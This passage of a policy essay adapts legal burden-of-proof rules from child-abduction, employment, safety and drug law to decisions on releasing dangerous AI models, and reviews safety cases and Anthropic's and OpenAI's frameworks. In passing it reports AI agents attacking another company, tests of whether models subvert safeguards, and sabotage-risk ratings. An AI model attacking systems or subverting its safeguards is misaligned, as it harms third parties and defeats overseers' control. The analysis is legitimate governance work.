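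Her distinction matters for AI because a demanding standard of proof is easier to meet than it looks when a party has to prove only a risk of harm, rather than the harm itself. In the biology example, the evidence that the safeguards will fail is inconclusive. But if a reviewer could show convincingly that they have a 40 percent chance of failing, that might be clear and convincing evidence of a grave risk, even though it falls well short of proof that anyone will come to harm.

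The final ruling came more than five years after Saada's petition, against a target of six weeks. The search ordered under *Blondin* took only nine months of that. The trial, the appeals and the new evidence needed after Golan's death took up most of the rest. Without the exhaustive search, the case would have been shorter but would still have taken far longer than six weeks.

Other judges still return children under conditions they think will be followed. In *Radu v. Shon* (2023), the federal appeals court for the western states upheld an order sending two children back to Germany in their mother's care, although living with their father would have put them at grave risk. *Golan* leaves such decisions largely to trial judges, so similar families may get different rulings.

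### The European and British rules

Judges in the European Union have less freedom than American judges to refuse a child's return. Under Article 27(3) of the Council of the European Union's *Council Regulation (EU) 2019/1111* (2019), known as Brussels IIb, a court may not refuse return on grave-risk grounds alone if it is satisfied that "adequate arrangements have been made" to protect the child. An American judge may still refuse after seeing a sound protection plan. Voiculescu (2024) concludes that the regulation narrows the grave-risk exception.

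Even so, Brussels IIb does not contain an exhaustion rule. The parent seeking return can provide evidence of adequate arrangements, or the court can check for itself, for instance by contacting the authorities in the child's home country. If nobody shows that such arrangements exist, the court may refuse return without proving that none could exist. The words "have been made" suggest that a plan someone might carry out later isn't enough. Courts have six weeks to decide at first instance, except in exceptional circumstances. If they refuse return, the courts of the home country can still decide custody, and a custody ruling that requires the child's return overrides the refusal.

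The leading UK case is *Re E* (2011), in which a mother had brought two girls from Norway and accused their father of abuse, which he denied. Hearing witnesses on every disputed incident would have taken months. The Supreme Court told judges to begin by assuming that the allegations are true. If the allegations would amount to a grave risk, the judge asks how the child can be protected. The judge may have to work out what happened only if protective measures can't meet that risk. The parent who opposes return carries the burden of proof, on the ordinary balance of probabilities. The girls in *Re E* went back to Norway.

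A reviewer of the biology model could use the same method. The biologists disagree about whether the partial answer would help a novice, and settling that might take long experiments. The reviewer could assume that it would help, and ask whether the proposed safeguards would stop an attacker from getting it. They probably would if only vetted institutions had access, so the reviewer can assess that option without settling the dispute. The safeguards did not meet that test for general release, so the reviewer still has to address the dispute there.

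### Whoever gains from an alternative has to name it

American employment law limits the search differently. If a warehouse requires a strength test that far fewer women than men pass, a rejected applicant can sue for disparate impact even if the employer never meant to discriminate. The applicant must first prove that the test causes the disparity. The employer must then prove that the test is job-related and necessary to the business. If the employer succeeds, the applicant can still win by showing that another test would serve the employer's needs with less harm to women, and that the employer refuses to adopt it.

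This is burden-shifting in the full sense because the burden of persuasion itself shifts. In 1989 the Supreme Court held that the employer need only produce some evidence of a business reason, but Congress overrode that ruling in 1991. An executive order of April 2025 directed federal agencies to give such cases low priority but did not change the statute.

In both employment law and *Golan*, the person who would gain from an alternative has to propose it, although the two seem to place the search on opposite sides. In a disparate-impact case, that person is the one challenging the practice, such as a rejected applicant who would benefit from a fairer test. In a child-abduction case, it is usually the parent seeking the child's return, who would benefit from a protective order. *Blondin* was unusual because it made the judge look for measures on behalf of a parent who might not have suggested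 any.

For AI, this would mean that a developer who thinks a stricter filter would make general release safe should propose the filter and provide evidence for it. A critic who thinks vetted access would deliver most of the benefits at much lower risk should propose that. But critics have far less information than the developer and may not know which forms of release are practical. If the whole disparate-impact procedure applied to AI, a dangerous release could go ahead because outsiders had failed to design a better one.

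The rules differ in who has to raise a safeguard or alternative, and in what happens if it is good enough:

| Rule | Who raises the safeguard or alternative | If it is adequate | Type of rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Blondin* (until 2022) | The judge, even if nobody proposes one | Return | Presumptive: return unless no arrangement would be safe |
| *Golan* | The parties, plus anything obvious | The judge may still refuse return | Presumptive until someone proves a grave risk, then discretionary |
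| Brussels IIb | The parent seeking return, or the court through its own inquiries | The court may not refuse return on grave-risk grounds alone | Burden-shifting, though the court can help |
| *Re E* | Usually the parent seeking return | Return, in the ordinary case | Presumptive: the burden stays with the parent who opposes return |
| Disparate impact | The person challenging the practice | The employer loses if it refuses to adopt it | Burden-shifting |

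### From returning a child to releasing a model

The judges in these cases were deciding what should happen to children, and none of their opinions mentions AI. The comparison below extends their reasoning to AI deployment and has no legal authority.

| Child-abduction case | AI release |
|---|---|
| Return to the home country | Release under a particular deployment option |
| Proof of a grave risk | Evidence that the model crosses a capability threshold and that its safeguards have a serious gap |
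| Ameliorative measures | Further mitigations, or a narrower deployment option |
| Measures that a parent proposes | Safeguards that the developer proposes |
| Measures that the circumstances obviously suggest | A fix that follows directly from the gap, or a safeguard that other developers commonly use |
| A danger too serious for conditions | Publication of weights that contain knowledge of how to build a weapon |
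| Conditions that a parent will probably disobey | Terms of use that an attacker will ignore |
| Leaving custody to the courts at home | Leaving wider questions, such as whether anyone should build such models, to legislators |
| A six-week target | A deadline for the review |

The table's least exact pairing is grave risk with a capability threshold. A judge who finds a grave risk has already looked at the child's particular circumstances. A capability threshold shows only what a model can do without safeguards, so the table also includes the gap in the safeguards. Otherwise, a reviewer could refuse every capable model before looking at any protection.

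### Where the comparison is weak

Under the Convention, the default is to return the child, whereas under OpenAI's and Meta's frameworks, the default is to withhold a model that is over the threshold. This difference strengthens the case against requiring developers to exhaust every mitigation. American judges start out strongly in favor of return, yet they can refuse it without examining every measure that might make it safe. A reviewer who starts out against release has even less reason to search for ways to allow it.

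That argument is limited because *Golan* interprets only one treaty. Sotomayor noted that the Convention leaves each country free to require a search, and Congress had not done so. EU lawmakers chose differently for their own courts, and Congress itself once required regulators to search for milder rules, a requirement that led a court to strike down the asbestos ban. *Golan* therefore doesn't prove that exhaustive searches are always wrong, though its reasons can still be persuasive where they fit a new setting.

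The concern about delay applies to only some AI cases. A child suffers from uncertainty while a court looks for protective measures. Holding back an unreleased model does less harm, so its reviewer can take longer than a judge can. A reviewer doesn't have that extra time when the model is already in public use.

A mistaken refusal is also easier to correct for a model than for a child. Children settle into their new homes, and the *Blondin* courts counted the disruption of that settled life as part of the harm of a return. So a refusal to return a child grows harder to reverse with each year. A developer can apply again next month with a better filter. The model may have lost some of its value to newer ones by then, but it can still be released. If refusals are easy to revisit, reviewers can search less before refusing. A decision to publish weights deserves more searching, because the developer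 can't take them back.

Protective measures for a child are hard to test in advance. The trial judge had to predict whether Saada would obey an Italian order, because there was no way to test this without returning the boy. An AI developer can pay testers to attack a filter for weeks before anyone relies on it, so reviewers of AI models can reasonably ask for test results instead of accepting a prediction.

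The biggest weakness of the comparison is the difference in who decides. A judge has no stake in whether the child goes home, and each parent has a strong reason to expose flaws in the other's plan. At an AI company, the chief executive has a large stake in the release, and often nobody has the job of arguing against it. The Supreme Court trusted trial judges with discretion partly because appeals courts can correct them, but under the company frameworks described earlier, no outsider can correct the executive. An executive with the same discretion could refuse to hear about further safeguards and still approve the release. A limited search therefore suits an outside regulator best. Inside a company, it should reduce only the work reviewers must do before refusing a release, and executives should not be able to use it to justify skipping safeguards before approving one.

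### A draft rule for AI reviewers

A version of the *Golan* approach for AI might have five parts:

1. Before refusing a deployment option because its safeguards have not been shown to suffice, the reviewer considers every further safeguard or narrower option that the developer has proposed on time, with evidence. The reviewer also considers any that the test results or common industry practice obviously suggest.
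2. The reviewer may reject a proposal, with brief written reasons, if the deployment option would defeat it, if it depends on people who are unlikely to comply, or if nobody could build and test it before the deadline.
3. The reviewer sets the deadline at the start, and the model stays unreleased until then. If the model is already in use, the developer suspends access to the dangerous functions.
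4. If the reviewer is still unsure at the deadline, the answer is no. The reviewer records the risk as unmitigated, and calls it unmitigable only if the evidence rules out every available safeguard.
5. The developer can apply again whenever it has new evidence.

The fourth part follows the presumption in OpenAI's and Meta's frameworks, not *Golan*, which leaves a judge free to decide either way after finding a grave risk. A legislature that wanted to favor release could keep the other four parts and reverse this one. The reviewer would search just as much, but a model whose safety remained in doubt would be released.

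Approval under this rule should also lapse if the facts that justified it change. The plan for Golan's son looked sound in August 2022 but had failed by January because it depended on one person. An AI safeguard might depend just as heavily on a monitoring team that the developer later cuts, or on an identity check that attackers learn to fool.

### The rule applied to the biology model

Suppose the reviewer of the biology model sets a deadline of 30 days. In the tests for general release, the testers got their partial answer by splitting a question between several accounts. Linking accounts by payment details is an obvious mitigation, and the reviewer has to consider it even if the developer never mentions it. But the developer has not tested it, and an attacker could pay with other people's cards. The developer also suggests a stricter biology filter that its engineers have not built. The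 reviewer can reject both in a few sentences, refuse general release, and record the risk as unmitigated. If the developer tests account linking over the following months and finds that it works, the developer can apply again.

The developer has already applied for access for vetted institutions and supported the request with good evidence, so the reviewer approves it. If the developer had asked only for general release, hoping to force an all-or-nothing decision, the reviewer would still have had to consider vetted access, because developers commonly restrict who can use a dangerous model.

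Open weights take the least time to review, because publication defeats nearly every safeguard at once. If the developer proposes training a new model without the dangerous biology, the reviewer can decline to wait, since nobody could train and test it in 30 days, and it would be a different model with its own application. The evidence is probably strong enough for the reviewer to record the present model's risk as unmitigable under open-weight release.

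These results match those of the presumptive rule in the earlier comparison. The limited search adds a written account of which alternatives the reviewer considered and why each fell short. This account shows the developer what to fix and lets a court or the public see whether the reviewer missed something simple.

A developer could still overwhelm the reviewer with proposals. The evidence requirement and fixed deadline should limit this, because untested ideas take little time to reject and late ones can wait for the next application. Arguments over which safeguards are obvious will be harder to avoid. Regulators could reduce them by publishing a list of standard safeguards, perhaps starting from the Frontier Model Forum's five kinds, and updating it as testers learn what works. A reviewer who had checked that list and the developer's own proposals could then refuse the application, even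 if someone later thought of another safeguard.

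## The case for making the developer prove safety, with no search owed before refusal

Under the draft rule above, a reviewer still has to answer the developer's proposals before refusing a release. A stricter approach would remove that duty and keep only the presumptive rule described earlier, that a model over a capability threshold stays unreleased until its developer shows that the safeguards are sufficient. Nobody would have to prove that the risk is unmitigable, and the reviewer wouldn't have to think of a safeguard that might have worked.

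### Who defends this view

Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024) contains an early version of this idea. If a model has a certain dangerous ability, the developer delays deployment, or even development, until certain mitigations are in place. Wasil, Clymer and colleagues went further the same year in *Affirmative Safety*. They wanted developers of high-risk AI to give a regulator positive evidence, not just the absence of known dangers, that their work keeps risks below limits the regulator has set. In an earlier version of its policy, Anthropic also promised that once its models passed a further threshold, it would make an "affirmative case" that it had reduced the risks from models with misaligned goals to acceptable levels.

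*A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) turns the idea into a procedure. A developer pairs each measure of danger, such as a score on a hacking test, with a measure of how well its safeguards work. If the danger score reaches a set level before the safeguards reach a matching one, development goes on hold until they do. The paper also says that few mitigations exist for the gravest risks, so developers mostly control those risks by limiting what their models can do. If that is right, a long search for safeguards would often find nothing.

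OpenAI's leaders have endorsed similar rules. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Lehane (2026) wrote that OpenAI would slow or stop systems it "cannot sufficiently safeguard", where "cannot" is as ambiguous as it is in the Seoul commitments. Altman and Brockman avoided this ambiguity in their call for shared limits, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They wrote that passing each capability threshold "should require demonstrating that sufficient safeguards are in place", so a developer that can't demonstrate this would have to stop, even if better safeguards might exist. As Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* points out, the essay doesn't say what would happen to a company that ignored the rule.

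The best reason to make developers prove safety is that it encourages them to test their models. A developer trained the model, can test it more thoroughly than anyone else, and profits from its release. If a reviewer had to prove that the model was dangerous, the developer would gain by testing less, because each test might produce evidence against release. When the developer has to prove safety, missing evidence counts against release.

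### How a safety case works

The usual way to meet this burden is a safety case. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) ties each case to a given operational context, so a case for one deployment option does not cover another. For the biology model, the main claim might be that limiting access to vetted institutions keeps the chance of a catastrophe below a stated limit.

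The argument breaks this claim into smaller ones that someone can check. These are that only institutions whose identity the developer has confirmed can reach the model, that each holds one account, and that monitoring will catch a rogue employee before any harm occurs. To gather evidence, testers might try to open a false account, or one of them might pose as the rogue employee. Someone who did not write the case then challenges it, perhaps by asking what happens if a thief steals a laboratory's password. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes the arguments as "defensible", and an argument has to be challenged before anyone can know whether it is defensible.

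A safety case that needs all its claims to be true can be much less certain than any one of them. With five independent claims, each of which the reviewer is 95 percent sure of, the chance that all five hold is 0.95⁵, or about 77 percent. To be 99 percent sure of the whole case, the reviewer would have to be about 99.8 percent sure of each claim.

Anthropic's Risk Report of August 2026 contains a real example. Its 186 pages cover misalignment, automated research, and chemical and biological weapons, according to *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, a reader's guide to the report. In outline, the argument about misuse for biological weapons depends on this chain:

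1. The models may know enough to help someone build a weapon, so something has to stop them from passing that knowledge on.
2. Blocking classifiers, which are automatic filters, recognise such help and stop it.
3. The classifiers run wherever people use the models.
4. People therefore cannot get substantial help with a weapon from the models.

The third claim was false for eleven months. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes Anthropic's disclosure in the report that, from May 2025 to April 2026, the classifiers did not cover conversations in which contractors gave feedback on the models. Even perfect evidence for the second claim would not have helped, because a filter can't block conversations it isn't applied to. The gap shows that a safety case can fail because of a configuration problem that no test of the filter itself would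 catch, though it does not show that any contractor obtained dangerous help. thezvi, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, gave the company credit for disclosing problems it could have kept to itself.

METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* found that this part of Anthropic's February 2026 report did not adequately support its conclusion. The reviewers had seen passages that Anthropic withheld from the public and received answers to more than two dozen questions. The conclusion may still have been true, but if developers had to prove safety, a gap in the argument would be enough to keep a model unreleased until the developer filled it. Anthropic's own policy does not let a review block a release in this way.

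OpenAI's September post, *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, is more a list of good practices than a finished safety case. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer in three key ways*, the practices include keeping tamper-proof records of what AI agents do, and live monitoring that pauses a training run before it leads to harm. The guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, so a developer could follow all of them and still have no argument that a finished model is safe to release. OpenAI acknowledged that safety cases for AI would be hard to make as rigorous as those for aircraft, because models develop new and complex behaviour as they become more capable.

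According to thezvi's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the guidelines also call for the research lead, the head of safety and the chief scientist to approve a run, and for staff to record any dissent before it starts. He liked the list but doubted that completing all of it would amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced system. Good practices make an accident less likely, but a safety case must also show how likely an accident still is.

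In November, OpenAI described a safety review that a model must pass before it moves from research to use by employees, and another before outsiders can use it. The company relies mainly on isolation and monitoring during training, and more on the model's own good behaviour as access widens, so it needs new evidence at each stage.

### How sure the developer must be

How strong the proof must be depends on what is at stake. Suppose that releasing a model brings a benefit *B* if it goes well and a harm *H* if it goes badly, while withholding it brings neither. If *p* is the probability that it goes badly, the expected value of release is (1 − *p*)*B* − *pH*. This is positive only if

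*p* < *B* / (*B* + *H*).

If the harm *H* equals the benefit *B*, release makes sense whenever *p* is below 50 percent. The limit falls to 10 percent if *H* is 9 times *B*, and to 1 percent if *H* is 99 times *B*. In that last case, the reviewer must be more than 99 percent sure that release will not cause the harm, well above the 75 percent used earlier to illustrate "clear and convincing".

A good restricted option makes a wider release harder to justify, because *B* includes only what the public would lose if the developer did not release the model in this way. If vetted access would already provide 80 percent of the benefits at almost no risk, general release adds only the remaining 20 percent. With the same harm as before, *H* is now 495 times *B*, and the limit falls from 1 percent to about 0.2 percent.

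The result also depends on whose losses count. A company that expected to bear only a tenth of the harm but receive all the benefit would calculate a limit of about 9 percent instead of 1 percent. This is a good reason for someone other than the developer to set the limit. Campos and colleagues would leave it to regulators acting through a democratic process, as in aviation, where the US regulator accepts less than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. Their example for AI is much looser, allowing up to a 10 percent chance per year that a language model enables someone to damage critical infrastructure. By the formula, that limit makes sense only if the harm from such damage would be at most nine times as large as the model's benefits over a year.

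Developers often describe the remaining risk in words. Anthropic concluded in February 2026 that the risk of sabotage by its model Claude Opus 4.6 was very low but not negligible. In August, it raised its rating of the risk from misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low". A reviewer can't compare such ratings with a 1 percent limit until someone converts them to numbers.

For the biology model, nobody can reliably estimate *p*, the chance of a catastrophe. The reviewer's estimate leaves a 40 percent chance that the safeguards are inadequate for general release, but a catastrophe would also require someone to want a weapon, find the gap and succeed in the laboratory. If the chance of all this happening when the safeguards are inadequate is 1 percent, *p* is 0.4 percent and the developer may release the model, but if it is 10 percent, *p* is 4 percent and the developer may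 not. Testing the model won't settle which figure is closer, because that depends on how many people might try and how skilled they are.

Neither a developer nor a critic will be able to prove whether *p* is below or above 1 percent, so whichever of them bears the burden of proof will lose. More severe harms call for lower limits, and the lower the limit, the less likely it is that any evidence can show whether the risk is above or below it, so the choice of who bears the burden largely determines the outcome for the most dangerous models.

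A presumption gives the developer less to gain from choosing favourable guesses than averaging the plausible estimates would, though a statistician might consider averaging sufficient. Averaging often favours caution, because one high estimate raises the average more than one low estimate reduces it. For example, giving equal weight to 0.4 and 4 percent produces 2.2 percent, which is too high for release. But the average depends on which estimates are included and how they are weighted, and the developer usually makes those choices.

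### The duty to keep looking before going ahead

On this view, nobody has to search for mitigations before refusing a release, but the developer may have to search before releasing. British safety law has a well-developed version of this duty. Under the Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974, employers must protect their workers and the public "so far as is reasonably practicable". The phrase predates the Act, and its leading interpretation comes from *Edwards v National Coal Board* (1949), a case about a miner who died when part of an underground roadway collapsed.

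The Board argued that supporting every such roadway would cost too much. Lord Justice Asquith held that, before any accident, a mine owner must weigh the risk against the money, time and trouble needed to avert it. The owner may leave out a precaution only if there is a "gross disproportion" between them, meaning that the risk is insignificant compared with the sacrifice. The Board lost because it had not shown this.

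An ordinary cost-benefit test would let a company refuse a $15 million filter expected to prevent $10 million of harm. Under *Edwards* it probably could not refuse, because $15 million is not grossly out of proportion to the harm prevented. Britain's Health and Safety Executive has suggested that a precaution against a high risk to the public may be worth taking even if it costs up to ten times its benefit.

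Under section 40 of the 1974 Act, once prosecutors show that an employer exposed people to a risk, the employer must prove that it was not reasonably practicable to do more. In *R v Davies* (2002), an employer argued that this violated the presumption of innocence. The Court of Appeal disagreed, partly because an employer chooses to run a risky business and knows best what precautions it could have taken, and partly because the offence then carried only a fine. These reasons apply to an AI developer much better than Breyer's reasons for protecting an unconvicted person from jail.

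Read literally, section 40 requires the accused to prove that no further precaution was reasonably practicable, much as the exhaustion rule requires a reviewer to consider every mitigation. But the section 40 duty falls on whoever creates the risk, and meeting it delays the dangerous activity, whereas the exhaustion rule delays the refusal. The employer can also stop looking for precautions when the cost of doing more becomes grossly disproportionate to the risk. In practice, the parties mostly argue about precautions that are common in the industry or that the prosecutor names.

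The duty has to be added to the limit on *p*, because neither can replace the other. A developer with few good safeguards could do everything reasonably practicable and still leave a 5 percent chance of catastrophe. A developer whose risk is already below 1 percent might be able to halve it for very little money. The British standard would require it to do so, while bail law's preference for the least restrictive conditions would let it leave the risk as it is.

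### How drug approval handles missing evidence

Drug companies in the United States already work under a presumption against release. In 1937, a liquid medicine containing a poisonous solvent killed more than a hundred people, and the following year Congress required companies to send safety evidence to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before selling a new drug. Under that law, the default still favored sale, because a company could sell the drug if the FDA did not object within a fixed time.

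That default nearly let thalidomide onto the American market. Frances Kelsey, the FDA reviewer, received the application in 1960 and kept sending it back because the safety evidence was incomplete. She did not have to show that the drug was dangerous. By the end of 1961, doctors in Europe and Australia had linked thalidomide to severe birth defects. In 1962 Congress changed the default by requiring companies to get the FDA's approval, and it also required them to prove that their drugs work.

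Under the current statute, the FDA must refuse a drug if the company's tests do not show that it is safe for its proposed use, or if there is "insufficient information" to tell. The agency does not have to show that a lower dose or a stronger warning would fail too. When it refuses, it sends the company a letter listing the deficiencies and, where possible, suggesting how to fix them. The drug stays off the market while the company looks for a solution.

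A regulator can refuse a drug without calling its risk unmitigable, as the later history of thalidomide shows. In 1998, the FDA approved it for a painful complication of leprosy, under a programme that registered doctors, pharmacists and patients and required pregnancy tests. Kelsey had not needed to rule out such a programme in 1961. The company seeking to sell the drug for its new use later worked out the restrictions that made approval possible.

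The comparison with AI is weakest on testing. A drug company can try its product on a few volunteers, then hundreds of patients, then thousands. If 3,000 patients take a drug and none suffers a particular side effect, the company has good evidence that the true rate is below one in a thousand. An AI developer can't run a trial to see how often a released model leads to an epidemic. Drug approval also has drawbacks that its success with thalidomide can hide. In 1973, the economist Sam Peltzman estimated that the 1962 law had more than halved the number of new drugs and cost patients more than it saved them, though other researchers dispute how much of the fall the law caused.

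### Objections and replies

Critics object that nobody can fully prove a model is safe. Under the formula, the developer has to show only that the probability of harm is below a limit, which answers the simplest version of this objection. But to estimate that probability, the developer must list the ways things could go wrong, and MIRI's *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence* argues that such lists are never complete. An advanced model might do things nobody could have expected. thezvi had a similar worry about OpenAI's guidelines. Ruling out every possible threat would be as endless a task for the developer as considering every mitigation would be for a reviewer.

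MIRI, a research institute that warns of catastrophe from advanced AI, accepts the consequence and would halt any approach whose estimated risk exceeds its expected benefits. A less drastic reply is to ask for a more complete list of risks when mistakes are harder to undo. A developer that wants to publish a model's weights, which it can't recall, should have to allow for many more unforeseen risks.

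Another objection is that the rule protects large companies from competition. A safety case needs specialists, outside testers and months of work, and much of that cost is the same for a small company as for a large one. Lehane wanted safety requirements to cover only the few well-funded laboratories at the frontier and warned against entrenching incumbents, although he was writing for an incumbent. A capability threshold already exempts companies whose models aren't dangerous. A small company whose model crosses the threshold must still comply, and probably should, because a model that can help someone make a weapon is just as dangerous when a small company develops it.

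Regulators could still reduce the cost by paying for shared tests or publishing safety arguments that others may reuse. Makers of generic drugs, for example, rely on the original company's evidence once they show their product is equivalent. AI models differ from one another far more than a generic drug differs from the original, so a newcomer could probably reuse an argument about identity checks but would need its own argument about how its model behaves.

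The most serious objection is that a developer may write a persuasive case for an unsafe model. This happened with the Royal Air Force's Nimrod aircraft. In 2006, one caught fire over Afghanistan and exploded, killing all 14 people on board, although contractors had recently completed a safety case for the aircraft. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official review, found that the contractors had left about 40 percent of the hazards they identified unresolved. The people involved had widely assumed that the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for so long, and they treated the safety case as paperwork to confirm this.

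The natural reply is to have independent people look for flaws in the developer's safety case. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi describes agreements OpenAI signed with four outside groups in November 2026 to do this. One of them, Apollo Research, will send a team of six for four months to test whether training gave models a reason to subvert their safeguards, whether hard tests can provoke subversion, whether models have attempted it during internal use, and whether their reasoning would reveal it. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its reports, but may not ask it to remove a finding merely because it is unfavourable. thezvi welcomed the agreements but thought they fell short of Altman's promise to give evaluators the same access as employees.

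Access alone won't solve the problem if the challengers have no power over the decision, because a company that catches its own mistakes can still decide for itself that they don't matter. While developing Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic found errors in its own training, monitoring, evaluation and security. It judged them harmless at that model's level of ability but conceded that such standards would not be good enough for more capable models.

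### The rule applied to the biology model

Suppose a regulator sets the limit for the biology model at 1 percent. Open weights fail as before, and so does general release. The developer might reply that hardly anyone would exploit the gap the testers found, but it cannot show this, so the regulator refuses. It can refuse on the day it reads the test results, without considering account linking or the stricter filter, and it records the risk as unmitigated.

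Approval to deploy to vetted institutions is now less certain, because "good evidence" has to meet a numerical limit. Suppose the regulator estimates a 5 percent chance that these safeguards are inadequate and, if they are, a 5 percent chance that someone causes a catastrophe. The overall risk is 0.25 percent, and the developer passes. The second estimate is still partly a guess, but it is easier to defend for a few known laboratories than for the public.

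The developer then has to show that it can't reasonably do more. Requiring a second scientist to approve questions about dangerous pathogens would take the laboratories a few minutes each time and make a rogue employee's work much harder, so the developer must add this step. The developer could probably refuse to have its own biologists read every question before the model answers, if that made the service too slow to use and barely reduced the risk.

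The rule works less well if the developer applies only for general release. The regulator can refuse without mentioning vetted access, and vaccine laboratories then have no access until the developer applies again. A developer that wants customers has a strong reason to reapply soon, especially if the refusal identifies the claim that failed, as the FDA's letters do. But the laboratories will remain without access if the developer prefers to wait until it can sell to everyone.

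## The case for judging release against what competitors have released

A strict burden of proof on one developer does not constrain the others. If a rival already sells a model that could guide a novice through making a weapon, an attacker refused by the careful developer can go to the rival. Some developers therefore argue that a shortfall in safeguards need not rule out a release. They would consider how much the release adds to the danger that already exists or soon will, and what a careful company loses by holding back. OpenAI and Anthropic have both written this argument into their frameworks, in nearly opposite ways. Both need evidence about their competitors, but OpenAI needs it before it may relax its safeguards and Anthropic before it must delay.

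### OpenAI's conditions

OpenAI's 2025 framework covers the case in which another company develops or releases a model at High or Critical without comparable safeguards. OpenAI reasons that this could raise the risk to the world and limit what its own safeguards can achieve. If it can "rigorously confirm" that this has happened, it may lower the safeguards it requires for that kind of ability, but only if:

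- it judges that doing so does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm;
- it publicly acknowledges the change;
- it keeps its safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and shares information to support that claim.

Fortune (2025) reported criticism of OpenAI's shorter statement that it "may adjust our requirements" if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Under the full text, which is stricter, a forecast that a rival will build such a model is not enough to justify an adjustment, though a model the rival has built but not released might be.

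The Safety Advisory Group also considers the risk from other companies' models that have crossed the thresholds when it decides whether safeguards are sufficient. The three conditions do not apply to this step, so the group could find safeguards sufficient partly because a competitor's are worse, without OpenAI announcing that it had lowered its requirements.

### What Anthropic promised and what replaced it

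Anthropic's earlier promise not to train or deploy a dangerous model without adequate safeguards always had an exception, and Anthropic later widened it. Williams and Freund trace its history in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the Centre for the Governance of AI. The 2023 version let Anthropic loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless actor about to cause a global catastrophe. The next version let it lower its safeguards if another developer had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent protections. Anthropic would then invest significantly in persuading the US government to regulate.

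METR's original proposal for such policies, in 2023, allowed this kind of exception on two conditions. A developer that wanted to continue while others raced ahead had to exhaust other ways of preventing the danger, both technical and political, including intensive lobbying. It also had to tell its staff, its board and the authorities that its work was no longer safe.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), in force from 24 February, removed the general promise. The duty to delay remains only in the two clauses on highly capable models, in an appendix on competitors. The clause on having a lead applies if Anthropic has "clear evidence" that no competitor will soon have such a model. The clause on matching careful competitors applies if Anthropic has "strong evidence" that all competitors who have such a model, or soon will, can make a strong argument that they have contained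 the risk. If even one competitor is close behind and careless, or if Anthropic can't tell whether one is, neither clause requires a delay.

The appendix acknowledges that Anthropic often won't know enough about its competitors to tell whether a clause applies. Under OpenAI's framework, that lack of knowledge leaves the safeguards in place, while under Anthropic's it leaves the company free to go ahead.

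Anthropic has amended the policy four times since, including the April clarification that it may still pause in other cases. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) changed how the company measures an acceleration of AI progress, one of the two ways a model can count as highly capable. If AI tools speed up research but other causes slow it down enough that overall progress does not quicken, Anthropic will not count this as acceleration.

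### The argument for the change

Anthropic mainly argues that total risk depends on every developer. If one paused to build safeguards while others went on without them, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. The company added that this situation had not yet arisen.

Holden Karnofsky, who worked with METR on the 2023 proposal and led the rewrite at Anthropic, gave a fuller defence in his own name. He mainly argues that a company will probably lose the ability to prove its models safe long before anyone can prove them dangerous. Anthropic gives biology as an example. Its models pass most of the quick tests, so it can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low, but those tests do not show that the risk is high. It supported a long laboratory trial, which did not settle the question, and stronger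 models are available before such trials end. Karnofsky thinks a company that paused at this stage would look alarmist, encourage its rivals and persuade few governments.

He also thinks the old rules included requirements no company could meet alone. For more capable models, they seemed to require protection against state-backed hackers, and Anthropic cites a RAND report that calls the strictest such standard "currently not possible". Meeting the rules might have meant pausing for years.

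Karnofsky says that under Anthropic's old policy, a finding that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds would have triggered a pause, and that he felt enormous pressure to find that it had not, or that the safeguards were on track. He did not think the company had made unreasonable calls. But requiring developers to prove safety is supposed to reward careful testing, and here it gave the assessors a reason to avoid bad news. This is good evidence against letting a company apply a strict rule to itself, but weaker evidence against having such a rule, since an outside assessor would lose nothing by reporting that the model was dangerous.

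### Objections and replies

Critics have mostly objected to the loss of trust. thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, argues that people relied on the earlier promises in making important decisions, and that breaking them makes future agreements harder, between companies and with governments. Karnofsky replies that Anthropic had always reserved the right to revise its policy, and that readers should judge each change on its merits. thezvi partly agrees. He prefers an open change now to a quiet breach later, but he denies that a good reason for breaking a promise undoes the harm. The loss of trust matters for the new policy too, because Anthropic's duty to match careful competitors works only if companies believe what the others say about their safeguards.

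thezvi also objects that the new policy does more than restate the old exception. Previously a rival had to reach a threshold first, and Anthropic's own addition to the risk had to be small. Now Anthropic may be the first to reach it. The clause on having a clear lead answers this objection only for highly capable models, so it would not stop Anthropic from being first with a model that helps novices make weapons.

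Williams and Freund worry about losing the signal that a pause would send. It might have alarmed governments into acting, whereas calling the risk unacceptable in a report and then defending deployment probably would not. They are less troubled than some critics because they doubted that Anthropic would ever have paused. Karnofsky likewise did not believe that any leading company would slow down significantly because of such a policy. His prediction has looked less secure since August 2026, when OpenAI briefly paused some of its frontier training. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI said it was strengthening its safeguards because its own agents had attacked the AI company Hugging Face and because early signs suggested that Astra might be at the Critical level. Neither reason depended on what its competitors were doing.

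It also matters who judges the argument. As thezvi points out, the policy doesn't require anyone to approve the safeguards before a release, and a company that badly wants to release a model can always write a case that convinces itself. Williams and Freund suggested requiring board approval for models above a certain ability level. Karnofsky answers that outsiders can compare the reports companies publish, and that authors write more honestly when a bad finding doesn't force a pause. Readers may well get better information this way, but they still can't act on it.

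Williams and Freund argued in March that if the problem is that no company can act alone, Anthropic should push harder for regulation. Anthropic has since largely addressed this criticism. Amodei's proposals of June and November would let the government block a release, which none of Anthropic's competitor clauses can do.

### Small additions and a large total

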